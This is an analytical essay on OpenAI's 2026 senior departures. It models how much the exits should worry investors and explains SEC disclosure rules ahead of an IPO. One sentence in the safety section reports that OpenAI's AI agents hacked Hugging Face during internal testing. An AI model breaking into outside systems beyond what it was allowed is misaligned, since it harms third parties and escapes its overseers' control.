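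Now suppose the investor knows that the company is reorganizing its leadership. Reorganizations cause departures whether or not anything is wrong, so clusters of departures become more common in both groups. Say they occur at 40% of the troubled companies and 30% of the others. Then 80 troubled companies and 240 sound ones have a cluster, and the chance of trouble is 80 out of 320. The same exits now raise the investor's estimate only from 20% to 25%.

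How worried the investor was to begin with matters about as much as the exits do:

| Chance of hidden trouble before the exits | After the exits, no reorganization known | After the exits, reorganization known |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 13% |
| 20% | 43% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% | 47% |

OpenAI was clearly reorganizing in August 2026, which favors the right-hand column, but a reorganization can itself be a response to trouble. The Next Web made this point about the sales recruiters OpenAI had brought in, arguing that companies happy with their sales organization do not hire people to rebuild it.

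If troubled companies are twice as likely as sound ones to reorganize, news of a reorganization alone raises the chance of trouble from 20% to 33%, and the cluster of exits then raises it to 40%. That is almost as high as the 43% for an investor who knew of no reorganization. OpenAI's explanation is therefore reassuring only to the extent that sound companies reorganize about as often as troubled ones. OpenAI's rapid revenue growth makes this believable, since fast growth is a common reason to change leaders, but it is less believable given that the company had just fallen behind its main rival.

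Counting each departure as separate evidence would overstate the chance of hidden trouble, because the August exits were not independent. Brockman's growing role affected both Dresser and Malone, and Dresser had been doing much of Lightcap's old work. If an investor put the chance of hidden trouble at 20% and thought each exit was three times as likely at a troubled company as at a healthy one, treating the three exits as independent would raise that chance to 87%.

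Converting these percentages into dollars requires a further assumption about how bad the trouble would be. If hidden trouble would cut OpenAI's value by 30%, and the $852 billion valuation already reflected a 20% chance of it, raising that chance to 25% would lower the valuation by about $14 billion, or 1.6%. Raising it to 43% would lower the valuation by about $62 billion, or 7.3%.

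## How unusual the turnover was

Brockman said the exits were not atypical. Published counts of senior departures for 2026 range from seven to 14 because their start dates and definitions of "senior" differ.

### What the published tallies count

Business Insider's count is the highest, at 13 senior departures between January and August 21, and TechRadar adds Malone as the 14th. The Next Web counts seven senior people "gone or replaced" since April, including Malone, but names only six. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, also counts from April and lists 11 departures by July 13, four weeks before Lightcap's announcement.

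The Chinese list is longer mainly because it includes people who ran projects rather than departments. Three of them led Stargate. Joanne Jang headed OpenAI Labs, which explored new ways for people to use AI, and Clive Chan was a veteran of the company's chip project. The Next Web names none of these five people, and excluding them reduces the number of departures from 11 to six.

Changes of role are harder to classify than departures, and two sources treat Friar's position differently. 智东西 lists her and Lightcap as executives whose roles changed, separately from its 11 departures. It includes Friar because The Information had reported that Altman left her out of some discussions of OpenAI's finances after she told colleagues that the company was not ready to list in 2026. Hinchliffe finds that, of four prominent women OpenAI hired to build its business, only Friar is still in her original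 role.

Some people who leave OpenAI later return. Barret Zoph left in late 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Forlini reports that he returned in early 2026 and left again five months later. In April, The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* listed him among the leaders OpenAI had lost, although he was back at the company by then. The same list includes Lawrence Summers, who was a board member, not an executive.

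For comparison with 2026, that April article also reports that at least 12 senior executives left in 2025 and that only Altman and Brockman remain of 11 co-founders. The co-founder figure is weak evidence that turnover in 2026 was unusual, because it covers more than ten years. If the founders had left at a steady rate since 2015, about 15% of those remaining would have gone each year, which means an average stay of six years or more.

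The 2025 count of 12 is a more useful comparison. Thirteen departures in under eight months is a pace of about 20 a year, or two-thirds more. But the two counts came from different outlets, which probably used different rules. OpenAI also had a larger number of senior employees who could leave. Lightcap built the sales and partnerships team from 50 people to more than 700, according to 智东西, and Dresser's organization had about 1,200.

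### The 2026 departures by function

Merging these lists with reports of individual exits gives 21 names between January and August. In the table, a dash means that the reason for the exit or what happened to the post afterwards is unclear.

| Function | Person and post | When | Reason given | The post afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Barret Zoph, enterprise sales | June | – | – |
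| Commercial | Brad Lightcap, special projects | August | Starting a venture | – |
| Commercial | Denise Dresser, revenue chief | August | Other opportunities (probably pushed out) | Refilled |
| Commercial | Kaylin Voss, sales in the Americas | August | – | – |
| Product | Kevin Weil, OpenAI for Science | April | – | Abolished |
| Product | Bill Peebles, Sora video app | April | – | Abolished |
| Product | Srinivas Narayanan, technology for business products | April | Family | – |
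| Product | Joanne Jang, OpenAI Labs | By July | – | – |
| Product | Fidji Simo, AGI deployment | July | Illness | Split |
| Infrastructure | Keith Heyde, infrastructure chief | Early 2026 | – | – |
| Infrastructure | Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, Stargate | April | None given; all joined Meta | Sachin Katti oversees Stargate |
| Infrastructure | Clive Chan, chips | By July | – | – |
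| Infrastructure | Chris Malone, data centers | August | – | Split |
| Safety | Johannes Heidecke, safety systems | July | – | Interim successor |
| Safety | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | July | To work on AI safety outside the leading labs | – |
| Safety | Sandhini Agarwal, former safety team leader | July | – | – |
| Safety | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | Reported in August | – | – |
| Marketing | Hannah Wong, communications chief | Early 2026 | – | – |
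| Marketing | Kate Rouch, marketing chief | April | Cancer recovery | Refilled |

At least seven of these people left in April, compared with five in August if Bakalar is included. Lightcap's change of job and Simo's medical leave also became public on April 3. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that one of Lightcap's main new tasks was a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported on April 3 that Simo expected to be away for only "several weeks". Investors looking for a break in OpenAI's leadership would probably find it in April, days after the company closed its $852 billion round.

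A change in strategy explains much of the turnover in product. Weil, Peebles and Narayanan all announced their exits on April 17, when OpenAI was cutting what its leaders called "side quests". One was Peebles's AI video app, Sora, which cost about $1 million a day to operate and had fewer than 500,000 users, according to The Next Web. OpenAI also broke up Weil's science group and moved its work to other teams. Peebles plainly disagreed with the new priorities, writing in his farewell that a research lab lasts only by exploring many things. But the cuts were already public, so investors learned little new from these exits.

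The losses in infrastructure look more serious than the attention they received suggests. Hoeschele led the Stargate venture, and he, Hemani and Saharan all went to Meta, which was building its own data centers. Heyde and Malone also left, so OpenAI lost five leaders of its data center effort in well under a year. It did have other leaders to draw on. *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the company had already divided the organization into three teams in March and made Uday Ruddarraju technology chief for computing in July. This is probably the appointment that other reports mentioned without giving a name.

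The Next Web argues that a company can replace a sales chief within a quarter, but a data center program depends on individuals' relationships with utilities, planning authorities and builders. If so, these exits could hurt OpenAI more than Dresser's, because the company was projecting that it would spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030. Any damage would appear first as delays at sites in Texas, Georgia and Ohio.

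### Safety exits and the people who stayed

Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal all left in July, and the Financial Times reported on August 10 that Bakalar had also left, after less than a year and without an announcement. Heidecke left after OpenAI merged safety with research under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

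The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Heidecke's exit comes closest to the kind of warning McCormick had in mind, though McCormick was writing about other people. A few weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during internal testing. A head of safety could well have known about a serious problem before investors did. Heidecke is not reported to have left because of the incident, and the merger of his department is enough to explain his exit. Still, an investor looking for hidden risks had more reason to ask about his departure than about a change of sales chief.

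The next safety departures to draw wide attention came around the start of October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. It said that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the three responded in a public letter, saying their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. A count of executive departures would exclude all three, although they may have known more about the models' dangers than most executives did.

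Many senior people stayed through August, including Altman, Brockman, Friar, Kwon, Mark Chen, Glaese and Katti. In May, OpenAI had put four insiders in charge of the main parts of its product work, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product*. Thibault Sottiaux took the core product and developer platform, Nick Turley business customers, Ashley Alexander consumers, and Vijaye Raji advertising, growth and the underlying systems. None of the four is on the list of departures, so the people closest to ChatGPT changed less over the summer than the headlines implied.

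### OpenAI's pace as a base rate

Whether 20 senior exits a year is a lot depends on how many senior posts OpenAI has, and the company does not publish that number. If it has 40, each post changes hands every two years on average, and if it has 100, every five years. Brockman is in effect claiming that senior jobs at comparable companies turn over about as fast.

Other outlets offer judgments instead of counts. 智东西 writes that executives often leave before a listing, but that the number and range of exits at OpenAI are rare even in Silicon Valley. Carmel, the securities lawyer, shared that view. Demis Hassabis also stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, an OpenAI rival, in the same week as Lightcap's announcement, but one resignation is little evidence of a rival's yearly turnover rate.

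How long people stayed is more revealing. News reports give this for 11 of the 21, and six of those had been at OpenAI for less than 18 months: Simo, Dresser, Malone, Bakalar, Voss and, in his second spell, Zoph. The other five had stayed for about two to nine years. So the turnover seems to come at least as much from OpenAI recruiting senior people quickly and then losing them, changing their jobs or changing its mind as from veterans cashing in their shares. It is reasonable to hold that against OpenAI's management, even if none of the six left because of hidden trouble.

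OpenAI had lost leaders in groups before. Murati and two other senior people resigned in September 2024 while the company was preparing a new corporate structure (Meyer and Goldman, 2024). Including April, July and August 2026, three or more senior people left in at least four of 24 months.

### The odds of three exits in one month

A simple calculation shows how rare such a month should be. Suppose a company has 15 senior posts and each has a 20% yearly chance of an exit. The company then expects three exits a year, or 0.25 a month. If the exits are independent of one another, and λ is the expected number in a month, the Poisson formula gives the chance of three or more:

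1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

With λ at 0.25, the probability is about 0.2%, or roughly one month in 460. The table shows how it changes with the number of posts and the yearly rate. The last row matches OpenAI's pace of about 20 exits a year.

| Senior posts | Yearly exit rate per post | Expected exits a month | Three or more in a given month | Three or more in at least one month of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
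| 15 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 40% | 0.50 | 1.4% | 16% |
| 40 | 20% | 0.67 | 3% | 31% |
| 40 | 50% | 1.67 | 23% | 96% |

The last column is the fairer test because commentators singled out August 2026 only after several people had left. A company with 40 senior posts and a seemingly ordinary annual turnover of 20% would have such a month in almost one year out of three.

The result also depends heavily on who counts as senior, and the same definition must apply to both the posts and the exits. A list of the 15 top jobs would include Dresser's but probably not Malone's, because he reported to a vice president. Lightcap had left his top job in April, so August had one exit from that list, or two if he is still counted. At 20% annual turnover, the chance of at least one exit in a month is 22%, and the chance of at least two is 2.6%.

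A list long enough to include Malone should also include Bakalar and Voss, which brings the number of August departures to five. With 40 posts and 20% annual turnover, the chance of five or more departures in a month is below 0.1%. A longer list therefore doesn't necessarily make August look normal, because it adds departures as well as posts.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the departures were independent. Voss, formerly Slack's revenue chief, had followed Dresser from Slack and resigned a week after her former boss left, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. The three Stargate leaders went to the same employer. A reorganization can also link departures across a whole company, since one decision can unsettle a dozen people at once.

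Suppose the company in the earlier example, with 15 posts and 20% annual turnover, reorganizes once every two years, and each post has a one-in-five chance of an exit in that month. The chance of three or more exits is then 60% in the month of the reorganization and 2.7% in a month picked at random. If the same total number of exits were spread evenly over the two years, the chance in any month would be 0.6%. Clustering therefore makes such a month more than four times as likely. OpenAI reorganized some part of its leadership in March, April, May and July.

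August was a fairly ordinary month for OpenAI, given its high rate of departures. If exits were randomly timed, 12 a year would produce about two months with three or more exits over a 24-month period, and 20 a year would produce between five and six. OpenAI had at least four such months. Brockman was right in that limited sense, but his broader claim that the exits would be ordinary at other companies remains unproven. It looks doubtful unless OpenAI has far more than 40 senior posts.

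OpenAI had been losing senior people often since well before August, so any assumption that its leadership team was stable was already mistaken. Investors who knew this history had little reason to change their valuations because of three more exits.

### Greg Brockman's growing role

As others left, Brockman took over much of their work. He told reporters in July that he had spent the previous year mostly on computing power and developing models, according to Axios. When Simo went on leave in April, he began overseeing products temporarily. OpenAI made that role permanent on May 15 and kept him in charge of AI infrastructure. Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Wired report that the company still expected Simo back then and said she had worked with him on the changes.

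Simo's resignation in July meant that Brockman would not hand any of this work back to her. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026) reported that he would oversee the ChatGPT business. Parekh, citing The Verge, notes that he also gained what OpenAI calls its "scaling" arm, which covers nearly all of its commercial work. Simo had run two-thirds of the organization, and Brockman took on much of that in addition to infrastructure, so perhaps half the company or more now worked under him.

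In September, Brockman was also the public face of Astra, OpenAI's new model, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

Parekh expects faster decisions, which would come from having one person settle disputes between those who build a product, those who sell it and those who supply its computing power. That could matter a good deal as OpenAI competes with Anthropic for business customers. Brockman has also delegated some of the work. Malone now reports to Katti, so data centers no longer report directly to Brockman, and Rajic, Sottiaux and the other product heads run large areas under Brockman.

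OpenAI now has fewer people who could replace Brockman at short notice. Simo's illness showed how quickly the company can lose someone who runs most of the business, though in April Brockman was available to take over. He has been away before. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that he began a sabbatical in August 2024, while other senior people were leaving. Murati was still the technology chief then, and Lightcap still ran operations. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had lost them both, along with Simo and Dresser, so a similar absence would leave Altman, Friar and Kwon to cover a much larger job.

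## What a company must disclose about its leaders

Before a US company sells shares to the public, it must name its top managers, publish what it pays some of them and describe any serious risk of losing them. These rules are long-standing, although the SEC could change them before OpenAI lists. A listing would require OpenAI to address questions such as how much it depends on Greg Brockman, which outsiders had to work out from news reports in the summer of 2026.

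### From the confidential draft to the first day of trading

Outsiders learn almost nothing about management from a confidential submission, the step OpenAI took in June. In a typical notice, published on June 1, Anthropic (2026) said that it had submitted a draft Form S-1 for a sale of common stock, that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price, and that the offering depended on market conditions. Fortune (2026) warned that many confidential filings never lead to an offering, and that companies sometimes withdraw them without the public hearing about it.

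SEC staff review the draft and send written comments, usually within about a month, and the company revises the document until the staff have no further comments. The staff check whether the disclosure is complete and clear, but do not judge the managers' ability. They might ask a company that warns vaguely about losing "key personnel" to say whom it means. The SEC publishes the comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so people who buy in the IPO cannot read them before they buy.

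The public filing is the first real source on a company's management. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, when managers present the company to large investors. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, nearly five months after its first draft, so its roadshow could not begin before November 10.

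OpenAI's earlier drafts could be unusually informative. The company submitted the first one while Dresser was revenue chief and Simo was on leave, and the final version that investors rely on will presumably list neither as an executive. Readers could compare the two to see how the company's account of its leadership changed over the summer and whether its lawyers strengthened the warning about departures.

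Companies keep amending the document after it becomes public. Anthropic amended its filing a week after first making it public, adding third-quarter results that showed an operating loss of $567 million after a second-quarter profit of $974 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An important leadership change in those weeks would also call for an amendment.

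On the roadshow, which often lasts one or two weeks, fund managers can question the chief executive and finance chief. Companies usually post a recorded presentation that anyone can watch, but small investors do not hear the private questions and answers. After the roadshow, the SEC declares the registration effective, the company and its banks set the price, and trading normally starts the next day.

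### Which of the August three the filing would name

Item 401 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the non-financial parts of a filing, requires a company to give the names, ages and positions of its directors and executive officers, along with their business experience over the past five years. The company must also report certain legal troubles from the past ten years, such as bankruptcies and fraud judgments. The rule is meant to help investors evaluate management, as the law firm Olshan explains in *Practice Pointers for Better Disclosure of Director and Executive Officer Professional Biographies*. The same information goes into annual reports and the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before they vote, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Understanding Regulation S-K Item 401* (2026).

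The SEC defines a company's executive officers as its president, any vice president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function (such as sales, administration or finance), and anyone else who makes policy for the company, whatever their title. Dresser ran all of OpenAI's sales, so she almost certainly qualified. Lightcap qualified while he was chief operating officer. Whether he still did after April depends on how much say he kept over company policy while working on special projects.

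Malone's case is less clear. Data centers are arguably a principal function at OpenAI, given how much it spends on them, but by the time he left he reported to a vice president, which makes it less likely that OpenAI would have listed him. Another part of Item 401 might still have applied. It requires a company going public to identify employees who are not executive officers but make significant contributions to the business, such as production managers, sales managers and research scientists. Companies have considerable discretion in deciding who fits that description.

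These requirements apply to people who hold their posts when the company files. The SEC staff confirmed in 2008 that an annual report should list current officers, not those who served during the previous year. A prospectus dated 2027 would therefore describe Dali Rajic's career at Wiz and Zscaler in the management section, but would not need to mention there that he had replaced someone after eight months. An investor who read only that section would see a complete team, and only the starting dates would show how recently it had formed.

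### Pay, including that of people who left

Departed executives are more likely to appear in the pay tables. Under Item 402, a large company reports the pay of everyone who served as chief executive or chief financial officer during its last financial year, and of the three best-paid other executive officers still serving at the end of that year. It must also report the pay of up to two people who would have been among those three if they had still been executive officers at year-end. The tables include severance, share awards and shares that vested. McCormick lacked these facts when he guessed at what Dresser had given up.

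Whether Dresser would appear in the main pay table depends partly on when OpenAI granted her shares. The table counts an award in full in the year of the grant, and a company new to the market has to cover only its last completed year. If OpenAI made the grant when it announced her appointment in December 2025, the June draft might show it, because the award would count toward 2025 and she held her post at the end of that year. A prospectus filed in 2027 would cover 2026, when she may have received only a salary and any severance, which might be too little to put her in the table. If OpenAI made the grant in early 2026, the 2027 prospectus might show it instead.

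A single year's pay can be misleading. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, earned $720,250 in 2025, but the company had given him options on 1.4 million shares when it hired him in 2024, according to *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Chief executive Dario Amodei made $18 million, and his sister Daniela, the president, made $16.4 million. In 2026 the board also promised both of them more shares, some of which depend on their staying and some on Anthropic's IPO. If OpenAI's awards carry similar conditions, its prospectus should disclose them, and readers could then judge much better what someone lost by leaving in August.

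### Why a finance chief matters more to the filing

The Securities Act of 1933 requires the company, its chief executive, its finance chief, its chief accountant or controller, and a majority of the board to sign the registration statement. A revenue chief does not have to sign. Under Section 11, people who bought the registered shares can sue the company, everyone who signed, every director and the underwriting banks if the statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a necessary material fact when it took effect. They can recover losses measured from the price they paid, up to the offering price.

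The company has almost no defense against such a claim. Other defendants can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document. If Sarah Friar left shortly before the listing, her successor would have to sign for accounts prepared under Friar, with little time to check them. The banks would want to know why she had left, and the offering might well be delayed. If a revenue chief left, OpenAI could respond by changing a biography and perhaps a risk warning.

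After the listing, the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify every quarterly and annual report. Another disclosure rule, in eCFR's *Code of ethics*, also specifically covers a company's chief executive, finance chief and accounting officer. Other executives may still matter just as much to the business. A weak sales chief, for example, could cost OpenAI far more revenue than a gap in the finance department, but would not delay the paperwork in the same way.

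Banks conduct due diligence, an investigation of the company and its managers before the company sells shares, to establish their legal defense under Section 11. Bankers and their lawyers normally run background checks on directors and officers, have them fill in long questionnaires, interview them separately and call the company's customers. They also read employment and separation agreements, and they question management again just before pricing and before the sale closes. In a 1968 case about the bowling-alley builder BarChris, a federal court ruled that underwriters had to verify what management told them as far as they reasonably could.

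For OpenAI, such checks could answer much of what outsiders were guessing at in August. Bankers can ask to see the terms of Dresser's departure and try to speak to her. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names the law firms Cooley and Wachtell as working on OpenAI's listing. The findings of these checks stay private, though, and investors see them only through changes to the prospectus or a bank's decision to go ahead. The banks earn their fees only if the offering happens, so their willingness to proceed offers limited reassurance.

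### Sarah Friar's reported doubts

Friar's opinion of OpenAI's readiness deserves more weight than most executives', because she would have to sign the IPO filing. The Information reported in the spring of 2026 that she and Altman disagreed about the timetable. Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter, while Friar thought the company would not be ready in 2026, according to Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI’s Executives Divided on its IPO?*. She reportedly cited unfinished procedural and organizational work and the risks in OpenAI's spending plans. She had also questioned whether OpenAI could support $600 billion of spending on servers while its revenue growth was slowing.

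Through a spokesperson, Friar and Altman told The Information in a joint statement that they were "fully aligned" on the importance of computing power and had both taken part in "every consequential compute decision" for more than a year. The statement disputes the suggestion that Altman had shut Friar out of financial discussions, but not that the two disagreed about when to go public.

The timetable later moved towards Friar's reported position. By August she was telling staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, and in November Brockman said at a Wall Street Journal conference that it would be ready in 2027, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. This doesn't prove that Altman accepted her reasons, since he was also reported to be holding out for a higher price. The later date is still mildly good news for investors on this point, because the company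 waited and Friar stayed. A finance chief resigning as the company pressed ahead, after warning that the books were not ready, would have been a far worse sign than anything that happened in August.

### What a listed company must report, and when

OpenAI had no duty to tell the public about any of the August exits. The reporting rules for listed companies begin when a company's registration takes effect, not when it sends the SEC a confidential draft. Private investors can negotiate for such information in their contracts, but everyone else relies on what the company chooses to disclose and what the press reports.

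A listed company must file a Form 8-K within four business days when certain officers resign, retire or lose their jobs. The rule covers the chief executive, president, finance chief, accounting chief, operating chief and anyone else whose pay the company had to detail in its latest filing. The table shows how this and the earlier rules would have applied to OpenAI if it had been listed throughout 2026. Several entries are judgments because they depend on pay and duties that OpenAI has not disclosed.

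| Person | Executive officer? | Signs the registration statement? | Form 8-K on leaving the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Friar (still in post) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brad Lightcap | Yes until April, then unclear | No | Yes, in April; possibly again in August |
| Fidji Simo | Yes | No | Very probably |
| Denise Dresser | Almost certainly | No | Only if she was among the best paid |
| Chris Malone | Probably not | No | Probably not |

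The rule would have drawn attention to Lightcap's change of job in April but might not have covered Malone. It would not have brought out the news much sooner, since reporters follow OpenAI closely and already break most such stories. A company does not have to explain on the form why an officer left, so OpenAI could have reported the date of Dresser's exit without saying whether she resigned or Brockman dismissed her. But if she was among the best-paid officers, OpenAI would also have had to describe any important new severance agreement with her, and a generous one would have been a hint about why she left.

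### Key-person risk and Anthropic's 94 pages

Key-person risk is the danger that a company will suffer because it depends on one or a few people. It belongs among the risk factors that Item 105 requires a company to disclose. The company must explain in plain English, under clear headings, what makes its shares risky. The SEC discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and any that are included must go at the end under a general heading. If the section exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

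The risk factors in Anthropic's first public filing take up about 94 pages, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, whose headline also lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) counts attracting and developing talent among the usual risks.

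When a company warns investors about its chief executive's reputation, they learn that it sees a connection between that person's public standing and its business. This is useful to know about Anthropic's Amodei, who has been in open dispute with the Pentagon. A company does not have to say how likely the harm is, what it would cost or who would take over. Anthropic says its risks in general "could adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition", which could describe a remote danger as well as a probable one. Readers also cannot infer from a warning about losing someone that the person is thinking of leaving, since companies include such warnings about founders who stay for decades.

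Investors can work out from the voting and board provisions in Anthropic's filing who would gain power if its founders left, which a general warning about key people would not tell them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, but that the trust will take over once enough of them leave. The filing also warns that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

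Mowshowitz calls most of an S-1 repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks the parts that count still need attention. The State of AI, a news site, stresses that risk factors are legal statements about what management believes could go wrong, made under threat of liability. Both are right, because liability encourages companies to warn about everything, which protects them if something goes wrong but makes it harder for readers to find the risk that worries management most.

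Liability also limits how vague a company can be about something that has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over reports that described a security failure as only a possibility after Google had found one. Anthropic avoids this problem by saying that its safety measures "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". OpenAI's lawyers would be wise to write about departures in the same way. After the exits of 2026, a warning that the company "may" lose senior people could be challenged as misleading unless it added that many had already left. Investors should look for that addition, and for any mention of Brockman by name.

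### Publicity limits, and how to read Brockman and Friar

A company may not offer shares to the general public before it has publicly filed its registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so an interview that stirs up interest in the shares can count as one. The SEC may then make the company delay its IPO, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 IPO, Google reproduced it in the prospectus, which made the founders' answers subject to the same liability as the rest of the prospectus.

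Companies may still issue a bare notice of a planned offering, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June, and keep releasing the factual business news they normally give customers. They may also meet large professional investors privately, before or after filing, to gauge their interest. A company is liable for false statements in these "testing the waters" meetings but does not have to publish what it says there. 0dev's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk*, an anonymous summary and so a weak source, describes Rao taking questions at Anthropic's pitch meetings about competition, pressure on margins and infrastructure delays. Large investors in OpenAI will be able to ask about Dresser or Brockman at such meetings, months before small investors can read a prospectus.

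OpenAI was subject to these limits when Brockman spoke to CNBC on August 17, which is a reason not to read much into how little he said about the exits. But the limits do not fully explain why he said so little. In the same interview he confirmed growth figures for July, which seems more likely to raise interest in the shares than naming a few companies with similar turnover.

Friar's remarks on August 19 are somewhat better evidence. She was speaking to employees, many of whom owned shares and could hold her to a date, and the public learned of her remarks only through a leak. She would also have to sign the eventual filing, so she had good reason not to promise a listing she thought the company could not manage. But she must have known that remarks to thousands of OpenAI employees tend to reach reporters.

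Investors had received the figures three days before Brockman confirmed them. Under an SEC rule called Regulation FD, a listed company that gives some shareholders important information must give it to everyone. OpenAI was a private company, so it could choose whom to tell first.

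## What research and earlier listings show about leadership changes

Investors can see from a prospectus who runs a company, but they need evidence from other companies to judge how a change of leaders affects a listing. Economists have gathered a good deal of it, much of it from startups that venture capital (VC) firms fund in return for shares. They have studied whether investors value a company's managers, whether replacing managers helps or harms a company, and whether exits reveal trouble that outsiders cannot see. These questions are separate because a company can be better off after losing a manager whom investors admired, and an exit that does no damage can still be a warning.

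### How much investors value the team

Early investors care who is in charge. *Attracting early stage investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) reports an experiment on AngelList, a website where startups look for funding. AngelList regularly emailed investors about selected startups, and investors knew that it included details of the founders, the startup's progress in the market or its existing backers only if they met a quality standard. The researchers sent out different versions of the email about the same startup, choosing at random which details to include. Zimmerman (2015), in *Shai Bernstein*, an article for Stanford's business school, explains that an investor who read nothing about the founders would therefore think less of them, although the startup was the same.

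In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues involving 4,500 investors and nearly 17,000 emails about startups, the average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team but not to market progress or existing backers. The least experienced investors responded to all three. Because the information was randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that it caused the responses, but the researchers measured only whether investors clicked to learn more, not whether they invested. The startups also had little history to examine, whereas an investor in OpenAI can look at billions of dollars of revenue and so has less need to judge the business by its managers.

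Chemmanur and Paeglis (2005), in *Management quality, certification, and initial public offerings*, argued that reputable managers can persuade outsiders of what a company is worth, which should make its shares easier to sell. They studied companies that went public without VC backing and scored their managers on measures such as business degrees and previous senior jobs. Companies with better scores attracted more institutional investors and better-known underwriters. They also had less underpricing, meaning their shares rose less above the offer price on the first day of trading. But good managers may choose good companies, so this comparison can't show how much an offering would suffer if one manager left.

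Research from 2025 suggests that investors pay too much attention to a startup's team. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses one VC firm's internal scores for more than 8,000 possible deals. A high team score helped predict whether a startup would raise its first $1 million, but not whether it would raise larger sums or succeed. Market and product scores better predicted rounds above $10 million and long-term results. The firm made these decisions between 2015 and 2021, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Should the 'Jockey' Come Before the 'Horse'?* (2025). The firm's scoring may not be typical, though the article calls the firm representative.

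Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, found something similar in France with a different method. They used official records on companies with and without VC backing to train a model to predict which new companies would do well. VC firms favored founders who were male, lived in Paris and had attended elite schools. Such founders succeeded more often, but the firms overestimated how much those traits mattered. If buyers of newly listed shares make the same mistake, a well-known executive's exit could lower a share price more than the loss to the business justifies.

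### Turnover on the way to a listing

Companies often reach the stock market without the managers they started with. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 VC-backed companies from an early business plan to the IPO and, where possible, to an annual report about three years later. The jockey is the management and the horse is the business. Only one company changed its main line of business over the whole period, while managers changed often:

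| | Business plan to IPO (median 34 months) | IPO to annual report (median 35 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Same chief executive | 72% | 59% |
| Next four executives still in the top group | 54% | 37% |

Some of the companies had no chief executive at the start. Of those that did, 84% still had the same one at the IPO.

Spread evenly over the 34 months, turnover below the chief executive was about 20% a year before the IPO. About a quarter of the executives who dropped out of the top group stayed at the company, so the rate of departures from the company was nearer 14%. After the IPO, the top group changed faster, at about 29% a year. OpenAI, with about 20 senior exits a year, would need roughly 140 senior posts to match the 14% rate, though the study covers only the top five jobs at each company.

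Kaplan and colleagues concluded that investors choosing between a slightly better team and a slightly better business should lean towards the business, because a company can replace poor managers more easily than a poor idea. They did not conclude that managers are unimportant. Companies in the sample gave up roughly 5% of their shares to attract and motivate a chief executive from outside, which suggests they expected that person to make a difference.

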